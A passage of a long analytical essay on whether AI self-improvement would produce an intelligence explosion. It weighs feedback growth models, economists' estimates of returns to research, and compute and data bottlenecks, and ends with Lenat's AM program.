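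This objection is better than the one about business plans because it applies to a single mind as much as to a company. But it doesn't settle the matter, because a more capable system may find the harder gains easy, and then it matters whether its ability rises faster than the difficulty. The historical record gives Hanson good reason to assign a low starting probability to any particular prediction of an explosion. But in almost none of his examples did the researchers themselves become more intelligent, which is the change Yudkowsky thinks would make the difference.

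Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about what good ideas look like. Hanson compares a mind to a city, which works well because people have got a great many details right. He thinks no brilliant theory could suddenly make a city vastly better, and he expects the same of minds. Yudkowsky expects some insights to open up whole fields at once. If Hanson is right, an AI's list of possible improvements is likely to be long and dull, and no single item on it will produce a dramatic jump. If Yudkowsky is right that some insights are rare and powerful, both of his outcomes become more likely. The AI will make larger jumps, but it is also more likely to miss the next big insight and stall.

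### Does feedback leave only two outcomes?

Yudkowsky's own method of replacing f(t) with f(y) gives an easy way to check this view. Suppose researchers of constant ability make progress in proportion to the square root of time, so that doubling their total progress takes four times as long. With feedback, these strongly diminishing returns give the equation dy/dt = √y, whose solution grows roughly as t²/4. It doesn't level off or reach infinity in a finite time. Yudkowsky told Hanson that feedback slows growth when returns are less than linear, but in this example it speeds growth up after a short time.

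Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth is faster than linear and slower than exponential for any growth exponent p between 0 and 1, not just for the square root. Growth neither flatlines nor explodes at any of these values.

Values of p just above 1 eventually lead to an explosion, but it may take a long time. The table below assumes that the first doubling of capability takes one year. Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand.

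| Growth exponent p | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 years | 23 years |
| 0.9 | 14 years | 1.9 years |
| 1.0 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1.1 | 7.5 years | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 3.3 years | 16 days |

At p = 0.9 the doublings keep getting slower, while at p = 1.1 capability reaches infinity after about fifteen years. Yet over a thousandfold gain, the two cases would look broadly similar to an observer, with about a decade of rapid progress in each. Since something would probably stop a real system long before its capability became infinite, the exact value of p matters less than the keyhole argument implies.

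How narrow the keyhole is also depends on which equations one considers. Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" because p has to be exactly 1. Ord discusses a similar case, in which growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. This looks almost impossible if the true equation is a power of A with a random exponent. He points out that this conclusion comes mostly from the assumed form of the equation.

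Yudkowsky's better version of the argument is about speed. He says, in the passage Hanson quotes, that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole." Computers run far faster than neurons, so the speeds people can comfortably follow are only a small part of the possible range. If the first doubling took an hour, p = 1 would give a thousandfold gain in ten hours, and even p = 0.9 would give it in fourteen. Diminishing returns that mild would make no practical difference. The argument depends on the assumption that an AI can find, test and install its improvements at the speed of a computer.

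The 2013 paper's account of Fermi's nuclear pile helps show how much this assumption matters. About 0.6% of the neutrons in the pile came out late, when the products of earlier splits broke down. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. With them, k was 1.0006, and because growth had to wait for the late neutrons, the radiation took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. Slow growth was possible only while k was in the very narrow range between 1 and about 1.006.

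It was narrow because so few of the neutrons were late. Suppose that half of all new AI improvements need a year of slow work, such as building chips, and that the rest take a day. With k = 1.5, each improvement leads to 0.75 quick ones on average, so one improvement grows to a total of four before the quick ones run out. Those four also lead to three slow ones, which arrive a year later and each start the process again, so the number of improvements triples each year. If every improvement took only a day, the same k would multiply the daily number of improvements by nearly 200,000 in a month. When half of the improvements are slow, k can be anywhere from 1 to 2 without growth this fast.

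Human researchers widen the middle range further, because an AI with k below 1 still multiplies the ideas people give it, and the multiple grows as k approaches 1. If k rises gradually, progress speeds up gradually, well before the AI could continue on its own. Progress would switch suddenly from a near-flatline to an explosion only if k jumped over this range. An AI that suddenly mastered AI theory might produce such a jump. But so far, AI systems have found better optimisation algorithms and faster ways to multiply matrices without first mastering the whole subject, which suggests that k may rise gradually.

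The two-outcome claim therefore needs a premise that feedback doesn't supply, which is that as an AI becomes more capable, the difficulty of its next improvements must either fall well behind its ability or rise well ahead of it. A system makes the improvements it can reach, so the ones left over tend to be just beyond its ability, and each gain in ability is partly used up by the harder work that comes next. Yudkowsky is right that a close match between difficulty and ability would be a coincidence if they were unrelated, but this connection makes a match more likely. He later described the fizzle, steady growth and the explosion as points along a spectrum. After comparing the growth of chess programs, chips, brains, economies and science, he concluded that no single law covers them all. How quickly difficulty rises with ability therefore has to be measured in each field, as economists have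 tried to do.

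## The view that ideas get harder to find but do not run out

Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky, that people take the easiest gains first, describes a slowdown in which researchers can always find more gains but take longer to reach them. Hanson's comparison of a mind to a city fits this view. A council that has rebuilt its worst road junction can move on to the second worst, and then to the third. It will never finish, but each repair will help traffic a little less than the last. An AI in this position would always have another improvement to make, so it could stall only because its progress had slowed, not because it had run out of ideas.

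Economists have written this idea as an equation and measured parts of it. According to their results, progress can speed up even while each idea is harder to find than the last, provided that the AI itself does the research.

### Fishing out the pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The first fish caught live in shallow water and bite easily. The remaining fish are warier and live deeper, so the wait between catches grows from minutes to hours, days or weeks. Thorstad gives examples from drug and farm research. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that US regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Developed countries raised their spending on farm research by more than 60% between 1971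 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

Thorstad doesn't think AI researchers would escape the problem of ideas getting harder to find. He accepts that they would have one advantage, since human researchers struggle to master an ever larger stock of knowledge and computers are good at storing it. But the easy ideas have already been found, so AI researchers would also be left with the harder ones.

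He argues against the claim that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate until it exceeds people by about as much as people exceed mice. That claim requires the acceleration to continue well past the early rounds. He points out that world population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed. He makes a similar objection to Chalmers, who defends the proportionality thesis by noting that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. That is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when almost all the easy discoveries were still available.

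This is a good argument against projecting early success forward. Thorstad's argument from falling productivity is weaker. He is right that even a slow decline becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement, but the amount of research also compounds if each cycle produces more or better AI researchers. Thorstad says in a footnote that his claim concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI systems could supply. Falling productivity alone therefore doesn't show that progress would slow down.

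Thorstad discusses both quantities in his response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who divides the design effort going into AI by the difficulty of improving it to get the speed of progress. Thorstad replies that Bostrom's reasons for expecting the difficulty to stay low mostly describe real but limited gains, such as training an AI on a much larger library. Settling the disagreement requires knowing how quickly difficulty rises compared with effort.

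### The idea-production equation

The economist Charles Jones published a model of this in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI software. With a constant δ to set the units, the equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computing power, A doubles. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises, and L is the amount of research labour.

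The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way.

The exponent β describes how much harder research becomes as the software improves. At β = 0, the same staff achieve the same percentage gain every year. At β = 1, A drops out of the right-hand side, so the same staff add the same absolute amount each year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Between these values, the yearly gain grows in absolute terms but shrinks as a percentage.

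With a fixed staff and any positive β, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last, but another doubling always follows. Like the smooth equations Ord discusses, this equation can't represent a system that has run out of ideas.

Software efficiency, A, can grow at a constant percentage rate only if research labour, L, grows too. The rate stays constant when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of L, so efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as labour. This ratio is the returns to research, r, and it is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

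### What happened with computer chips

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known measurements. It defines a field's research productivity as its growth rate divided by its number of effective researchers. If productivity falls over time, ideas are getting harder to find.

Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is computer chips. The number of transistors that manufacturers fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, which is known as Moore's law. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the study, puts the decline at about 6.8% a year, a rate that halves productivity roughly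 every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity across a range of industries, products and firms.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment from an economics research organisation, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as when Moore's law began, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did, and it is hardly surprising that this takes more people. The average chip researcher today adds far more transistors than one in 1971 but raises density by a much smaller percentage. The objection is fair as a point about language. For a self-improving system, the useful measure is how much each gain adds to the system's ability to do research, and neither the absolute gain nor the percentage is guaranteed to track this well.

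People who cite the chip figures against an intelligence explosion tend to overlook how fast chip density grew relative to research effort. Thorstad dates the eighteenfold fall in research productivity to 1971–2014, when density doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled just over four times. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. If the chips had been able to do the research themselves, in proportion to their density, the result would have been an explosion, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

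Forethought reports similar ratios, about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. Both are probably too high, because prices also fell as factories gained experience and produced in larger volumes, and the calculation counts those savings as gains from research.

### When the software does the research

Suppose AI systems take over all software research and the stock of hardware stays fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L gives dA/dt proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), so the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1.

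The table shows the first five doublings for r = 0.7 and r = 1.4, assuming that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes a month. The research columns show how much work each doubling takes compared with the first.

| Doubling | Research needed (r = 0.7) | Time (r = 0.7) | Research needed (r = 1.4) | Time (r = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 days | 1 | 30 days |
| 2 | 2.7 | 41 days | 1.6 | 25 days |
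| 3 | 7.2 | 55 days | 2.7 | 20 days |
| 4 | 19.5 | 74 days | 4.4 | 17 days |
| 5 | 52.5 | 100 days | 7.2 | 14 days |

Research gets steadily harder for both systems, but each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much work as the one before, so it takes 35% longer. At r = 1.4, each doubling takes 1.6 times as much work, so it takes 18% less time. A thousandfold gain, which is ten doublings, takes about four and a half years in the first case and less than five months in the second.

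A fixed staff of human researchers with r = 1.4 would need about 18 years for the same gain. Ideas would be no harder for them to find than for the AI at the same level of efficiency, but the staff wouldn't grow.

If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, both cases move closer to a constant pace. With λ = 0.5 and the same two values of r, each doubling takes 16% longer than the one before at the lower r, and 9% less time at the higher r. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, but how sharply it does so also depends on λ.

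Progress can also remain substantial for a while when r is below 1. Forethought calculates that the system with r = 0.7 would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, and compares this very roughly with the current yearly improvement of leading AI systems from better software and more hardware combined. Progress would be fast when the slowdown began, and the systems would already be able to do everything a human AI researcher does.

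### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought collected several such estimates, most from the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning Atari games by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
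| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition figure is the most relevant of these to current AI and the best documented. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Its estimate of r ranged from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this figure doesn't establish that r is above 1. Counting authors also misses changes in their ability or in how much time they spend on the subject.

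The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It compares a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Forethought itself advises readers to be especially skeptical of it.

Forethought then raises its estimate of r for AI, because training efficiency leaves out two kinds of progress. Developers improve models after training with better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which might double r. Software also gives AI entirely new abilities, which might double it again. These corrections are educated guesses, and they bring Forethought's best guess for r to between 1 and 4. But AI researchers had more computing power for experiments in every year that Epoch measured. If that computing power stopped growing, Forethought would lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

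That range covers nearly every proposed outcome. If the first doubling takes a month and λ = 1, a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, takes about 85 years at r = 0.5 and a little over three months at r = 2. At r = 0.5, the tenth doubling alone takes more than forty years, so progress has effectively stalled by then.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues revised the estimate of r to about 1. They assume that software efficiency and research effort each triple every year, the latter because staff numbers and the supply of chips have both grown at roughly that rate. Both assumptions are uncertain. Other studies they list put efficiency growth as high as tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1. One study finds growth of only 1.5 times a year for small models, which would make r about 0.4, and 2.5 times for the largest, which would make it about 0.8.

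Research effort is also hard to measure, because AI companies don't publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is rising faster than they assume and progress has not sped up to match, r is below 1.

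Their paper also tests the assumption that research effort, L, grows in proportion to software efficiency, A. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With r = 1, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, because 4.5 such gains roughly double the effective research workforce. From reports of how much AI tools help engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents became available. At that rate, doubling software efficiency increases research effort by only about half.

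They conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the feedback is getting stronger. This conclusion is sensitive to r. By their formula, a gain of 9% per point would be enough to sustain acceleration if r were about 1.7. That value corresponds to software efficiency growing about 6.5-fold a year instead of threefold, which is well within the range of published estimates.

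### One number for a whole field

These estimates are averages over years or decades in which thousands of people worked on each problem, not measurements of a single system improving itself. When one group got stuck, another could try a different approach, and new researchers brought ideas from mathematics, neuroscience or physics. Faster chips also made old ideas practical. All of this help counts toward r, but a system working alone would have much less of it.

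The figure for algorithms in general is an average over very uneven progress. According to Forethought, close to half of the classes of algorithm in the underlying study had basically no improvement in efficiency on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in under a year on average. Computer science as a whole kept advancing because people improved other algorithms. An AI whose next improvement depends on an algorithm that isn't improving would be stuck, even if the field's average were high.

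*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows mathematically that a group of laboratories can sustain accelerating progress even if none of them could do so alone. Suppose each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to further improvements worth 0.7 of the original there and 0.4 at the other. The total is 1.1, so gains grow as they pass back and forth. If either laboratory stopped learning from the other, it would have only its own 0.7, and its gains would die away. A researcher who measured only their combined progress would find enough feedback to sustain acceleration, even though neither laboratory has enough on its own.

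The value of r is also unlikely to stay constant. Forethought accepts that r has to reach zero at the limit of what any software can do on given hardware, and expects that limit to be far above the level of human researchers. Burtsev models such a limit for a single approach to AI. In his main example, research is twice as hard halfway to the limit as at the start, and five times as hard four-fifths of the way there. If the feedback starts out 2.5 times as strong as it needs to be and doesn't change, it stops being strong enough three-fifths of the way to the limit. A new approach could then move the limit further away, but someone would first have to think of one.

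Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress could falter much sooner. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if it makes that step a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half. The researchers call this a growth spurt. While it lasts, measurements of r would look excellent, and no one could tell from them that the next gain depends on a kind of idea the AI has never produced.

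The equation's treatment of labour may also not suit AI systems that improve themselves. In the equation, doubling L always speeds up progress as long as λ is above zero. That is reasonable for people, because two researchers with different training and experience rarely have exactly the same ideas. But when software becomes twice as efficient, the extra researchers may be copies of the same model. Forethought expects copies to waste less effort than people do, since they can coordinate better and share what they know. That would help them get through their list of ideas faster. But if every copy can think of the same improvements, a thousand copies will finish the list sooner than one would and then have nothing left to try. λ then falls to zero, and estimates of r based on human researchers no longer apply.

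## The view that ideas are plentiful and testing them is the limit

Some researchers expect a capable research system to always have more ideas than it can try, so they think running out of ideas is the wrong concern. A thousand copies of one model would soon finish a short list, but these researchers expect the list to be closer to a million ideas, and the copies would get through very little of it. In their view, progress is limited by the computing power, data and time it takes to find out which ideas work.

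### Combining old ideas

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones. Ten ideas give 45 pairs, and a hundred give 4,950. A hundred ideas combined three at a time give 161,700 possibilities. Most combinations are probably useless, but their number grows so fast that researchers soon can't examine them all. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to process "an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form."

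*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, a discussion of Weitzman's model, gives an example in which 1% of pairs of ideas yield a useful new idea. A hundred ideas lead to about 49 more, for a total of 149. These make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new. The new pairs add another 61 ideas, bringing the total to 210. If the same rule continues, the total is about 1,900 three rounds later and nearly 19,000 the round after that.

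If researchers can test only 5,000 pairs a round, they gain about 50 ideas each time, however many pairs are waiting. After twenty rounds they have about 1,100 ideas and have tested about 100,000 pairs, but the number of untested pairs has grown to more than 500,000.

By the same arithmetic, a system can also run out of ideas to try. Each new idea pairs with every existing one, so if 1% of pairs are useful, the multiplication factor k is about a hundredth of the number of ideas the system already has. A system that starts with forty ideas instead of a hundred has 780 pairs to try. These yield about eight new ideas, which lead to three or four more, and the process stops at a total of around 55. An AI that knew only a few techniques could therefore run out of combinations even if the research community as a whole never would.

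### How many of the ideas are good?

Weitzman's paper came up in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky wrote that economists don't ask where discoveries come from, and invited readers to correct him. Hanson pointed him to the paper, and Yudkowsky withdrew the remark. Ten days later he published his objections to the theory.

He complained that nobody had watched ideas recombine, and said that anyone who tried to build an AI on this theory would quickly find out how little it explains. He also thought the mathematics added nothing, because the economists' conclusion relies only on there being more ideas than people to explore them, and any other theory with that consequence would fit the historical data equally well. He doubted that good ideas were plentiful, and said his friends in venture capital would laugh at the claim that the supply of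 really good ones is unlimited.

Hanson asked whether a pioneering model's unrealistic parts made the whole field useless, or made Yudkowsky's own theories just as good. He preferred well-tested theories, and thought people should trust any theory less the further they took it from the cases it had been tested on. This is a reasonable defence of using economics, but it doesn't answer the point about good ideas, which is that a count of combinations is a poor guide to how many of them work.

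In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021), Charles Jones, the economist behind the 1995 growth model, considers both Weitzman's combinations and how ideas vary in quality. If quality follows an exponential distribution, in which very good ideas are rare and better ones rarer still, the best of a thousand ideas is about 7.5 times as good as the average idea, and the best of a million is about 14 times as good. Making the list a thousand times as long therefore less than doubles the quality of the best idea, and researchers have to find that idea among a million.

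### Can more thinking replace experiments?

*Experiment compute* is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from the computing power that AIs use to think of them. If AI takes over the thinking, the supply of thought can grow enormously while the number of chips stays the same. Whether the extra thought can make up for the shortage of experiments matters a great deal.

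Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how readily people switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff and a company responds by using 2% more of it per employee, σ is 2.

When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can keep raising output even if the other is fixed. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the fixed input limits how far output can rise. At zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. A factory with a hundred frames can't build more than a hundred bicycles, no matter how many wheels it has.

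The table shows how much effective research effort would rise if research labour grew a thousandfold and experiment compute stayed fixed. The calculation uses the standard formula with equal weights on the two inputs.

| σ | Gain from 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.893 | 16 times | about 325 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
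| 2.583 | about 330 times | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried two ways of estimating σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers.

The baseline estimate compares staff with raw computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so thought and computing power look like good substitutes.

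Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's biggest. Those models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing power became cheaper. Using the number of these experiments, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

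The two estimates have very different consequences for a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better software alone keeps AI progress accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the usual one, that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

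The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the companies' spending on experiments is largely unknown. Whitfill and Wu rely on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and apply that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Using a fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation for those experiments, so the equation's very close fit to the data is only weak evidence for it.

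In one check, Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently, and their baseline estimate of σ falls to 0.893, below the threshold of 1. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, and the practical difference may be smaller than it sounds. With the equal weights in the table, a σ of 0.893 would still allow research effort to rise about 325-fold before it reached its ceiling, whereas a σ near zero would stop the gains at once.

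More recent work has not settled the question either. Cunningham and colleagues include experiment compute among the possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, training data, and the computing power to train and run AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour could replace human labour and leaves the limits on experiments to future research.

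### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought describes several ways AI researchers could work with a fixed stock of chips. One is to use better software so that each experiment needs less compute. If someone found a way to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.

But this works only if experiments can stay the same size. As Whitfill and Wu point out, more efficient software lets a company do more in both its experiments and its main training run. If the main model grows to match, and experiments have to grow with it, the company can run no more experiments than before.

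Researchers could also run small experiments and predict what would happen at a larger scale. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. If small tests were always as informative as large ones, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time gain like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, the AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

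Careful thought could also make each experiment more useful. AI researchers could find bugs and design flaws before a run, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and compare the result with every earlier one. They could work more on prompts and scaffolds, which need less computing power to test. Forethought suggests they might also abandon machine learning for systems they could design directly, without training. That would remove the shortage of experiments, but it is the most speculative of the proposals.

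Long training runs are also an obstacle, because an AI that thinks faster still has to wait for them to finish. Forethought gives the example of a two-month run that becomes thirty times as efficient. The developer could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a system ten times as large. Repeating this would keep shortening the wait if efficiency kept improving.

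Fixed hardware could also reduce the supply of ideas. In the past, each increase in computing power let researchers look for algorithms that worked only at the new scale, starting with the easiest, so hardware growth may have kept renewing the supply. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that software might improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This would halve r, which the paper accepts "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion."

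### Data for techniques that nobody has used

An AI also needs examples to learn from, and people have written almost all of the best ones. Developers have improved their training data by removing poor material and paying experts to demonstrate difficult work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Improving the data becomes harder once an AI is as good as the best experts, because there are no better examples to collect.

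Forethought expects progress to slow at that point but not stop. An AI could think for longer to produce better examples than any in its training data. It could also set itself hard problems, since it is often easier to set a problem and check the answer than to solve it. In some areas, the data is already close to the level of top human work. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

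The other problem is learning new techniques. Forethought expects that when AI first matches people at AI research overall, it will still need many more examples than they do to learn something new. Current models understand the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, because they have learnt from a huge number of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. A technique that an AI has just invented comes with no such material, so the AI might match people on existing techniques but fall behind them on its own inventions. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax."

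An AI that learns slowly from examples would need to see the new technique used in many situations, so a paper about it wouldn't be enough. The AI could generate that material itself, but this would take time and computing power. A company could avoid that work by using only techniques its models already know. Forethought counts this as a loss too, because the company would give up promising directions, and the system's best new ideas would go unused even though its supply of ideas had been renewed.

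Forethought argues that these problems would delay an intelligence explosion, but that progress would still accelerate. Suppose three successive steps would have taken 10, 8 and 6.4 months. If each takes 50% longer, they will take 15, 12 and 9.6 months, and each step will still be a fifth shorter than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

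This reasoning assumes that the delay lengthens every step by the same factor. If each new technique were further from anything in the training data, that factor could grow. In this example, the acceleration would disappear if the factor rose by 25% from one step to the next. Forethought expects it to shrink instead, because better learning methods would eventually let AI master new techniques from very few examples. That is plausible, since people can do it, but the AI would have to discover those methods while it was still bad at learning new techniques.

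*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the news site Transformer, presents the case for a longer delay. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the research organisation GovAI, says AI research requires many skills that people learn through experience, such as running huge computing clusters and judging which projects are worthwhile. Much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC recorded their work, Reed thinks it would take months to collect enough data and the first attempt to use it would fail. He expects small delays like these to add several years to the process.

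Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds simulated tasks for training AI systems. He says the supply of human experts limits how quickly his company can work. For example, it needs to hire specialists in attacking AI systems, and the number of good ones is limited. According to Transformer, AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Tom Davidson of Forethought is more optimistic than Reed and McIntyre, and told the site that "the market economy will find a way."

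The two sides are closer than these comments suggest. Forethought agrees that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, and McIntyre's evidence is mostly about that stage. Reed's TSMC example is about making chips, so it doesn't show that software progress would stall. His more important claim is that even a very good automated researcher would be comparatively bad at coming up with new paradigms. If he is right, the AI might have plenty of data for improving its current methods but still lack the ideas to replace them.

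### Thousands of researchers with similar ideas

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development, but he expects progress to be closer to linear than explosive. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that adding more agents and computing power brings more repetition and waste. Agents based on similar models tend to try similar solutions. He expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

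Lambert gives the example of a researcher who manages AI agents. Three or four agents working on different parts of a problem help a lot. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a computation gets when parts of it run in parallel. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, 4 workers finish it about three times as fast as one, 40 finish it about eight times as fast, and 400 finish it just under ten times as fast.

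An AI manager might eventually handle more agents than a person can, though Lambert expects it to run into the same problem soon. His objection also casts doubt on the claim that ideas are plentiful. Ten thousand agents may produce a very long list, but if most entries are versions of the same few ideas, testing one will often predict the results of the others. The list then contains far fewer ideas worth testing separately than it has entries.

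Lambert also doubts that agents will know which ideas matter. They are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set, but a better score doesn't always make a model more useful. The best human researchers have to make many ideas work together without damaging the rest of the system. Lambert remembers similar excitement about automated searches for better model designs during his doctorate (2017 to 2022), and says those searches never changed his job. Today's agents can do far more, so this is only weak evidence. But his distinction between improving a score and choosing a good research direction matters if tests are expensive.

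### Choosing what to test

Suppose an AI has 1,000 ideas, of which 1% would work, and enough computing power to test 50. If it chooses at random, it finds 0.5 working ideas on average, and there is about a 60% chance that it finds none. If it chooses well enough that 10% of the ideas it tests work, it finds five on average, and the chance of finding none falls to about 0.5%.

| Ideas on the list | Tests | Share of tested ideas that work | Average number found |
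|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10% | 5 |

Having ten times as many ideas makes no difference if the AI can't tell which ones are good. Becoming ten times better at choosing which ideas to test helps as much as having ten times the computing power to test them.

Small experiments can provide some of this ability. Suppose a small test takes a hundredth of the resources of a full one. Testing all 1,000 ideas this way uses as much as ten full tests. If nine of the ten good ideas pass, along with 81 of the 990 bad ones, the AI is left with 90 candidates, a tenth of which work. Its remaining 40 full tests find four good ideas on average. But small tests are likely to reject ideas that help only in large models, and those may be the ideas the AI needs if near-frontier experiments are essential.

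Good choices also compound if they free up resources for more tests. Suppose each success lets the AI run 10% more tests, and new ideas keep the list as good as it was at the start. The AI that chooses at random goes from 50 tests a round to about 93 after ten rounds, while the better chooser reaches about 80 after one round and 173 after two. Someone watching the first AI might reasonably call it stalled, even though a few of its hundreds of untried ideas would work.

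But without new ideas, the better chooser soon uses up its advantage. It finds five of the ten good ideas in its first round, two or three in the second, and about one in the third. If only one of the original thousand ideas had been good, even a perfect chooser would have found only that one. An AI with plenty of ideas therefore still needs to keep adding new ones that work, and to be able to recognise them.

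A jump in capability may give an AI new ideas without the judgement to choose among them. An AI that chooses well among changes to familiar methods has learnt from many past successes and failures. If it then invents a very different method, it has new improvements to try but no record of which kinds tend to work. Its choices could be little better than chance until it has run enough tests to learn. Studies of AI research ideas can help show how serious this problem is if they measure whether the ideas work as well as how new they seem.

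## Do more capable systems have new kinds of ideas?

AM, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the mid-1970s, produced new ideas but couldn't identify the good ones. It started from set theory, reached numbers, and then produced mostly useless definitions. Lenat spent the next six years on a successor, Eurisko, which could write new rules for itself. The two programs are the best-documented case of a system running out of good ideas, although most of the documentation comes from Lenat.

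### How AM found new concepts

AM looked for interesting mathematical concepts and relationships between them, but it didn't try to prove anything. It started with 115 concepts, such as lists and the union of two sets, and 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for what to do in a certain kind of situation (Lenat, 1982, *The Nature of Heuristics*). For example, one heuristic was that if hardly anything passes a test, AM should look for a less strict version of the test.

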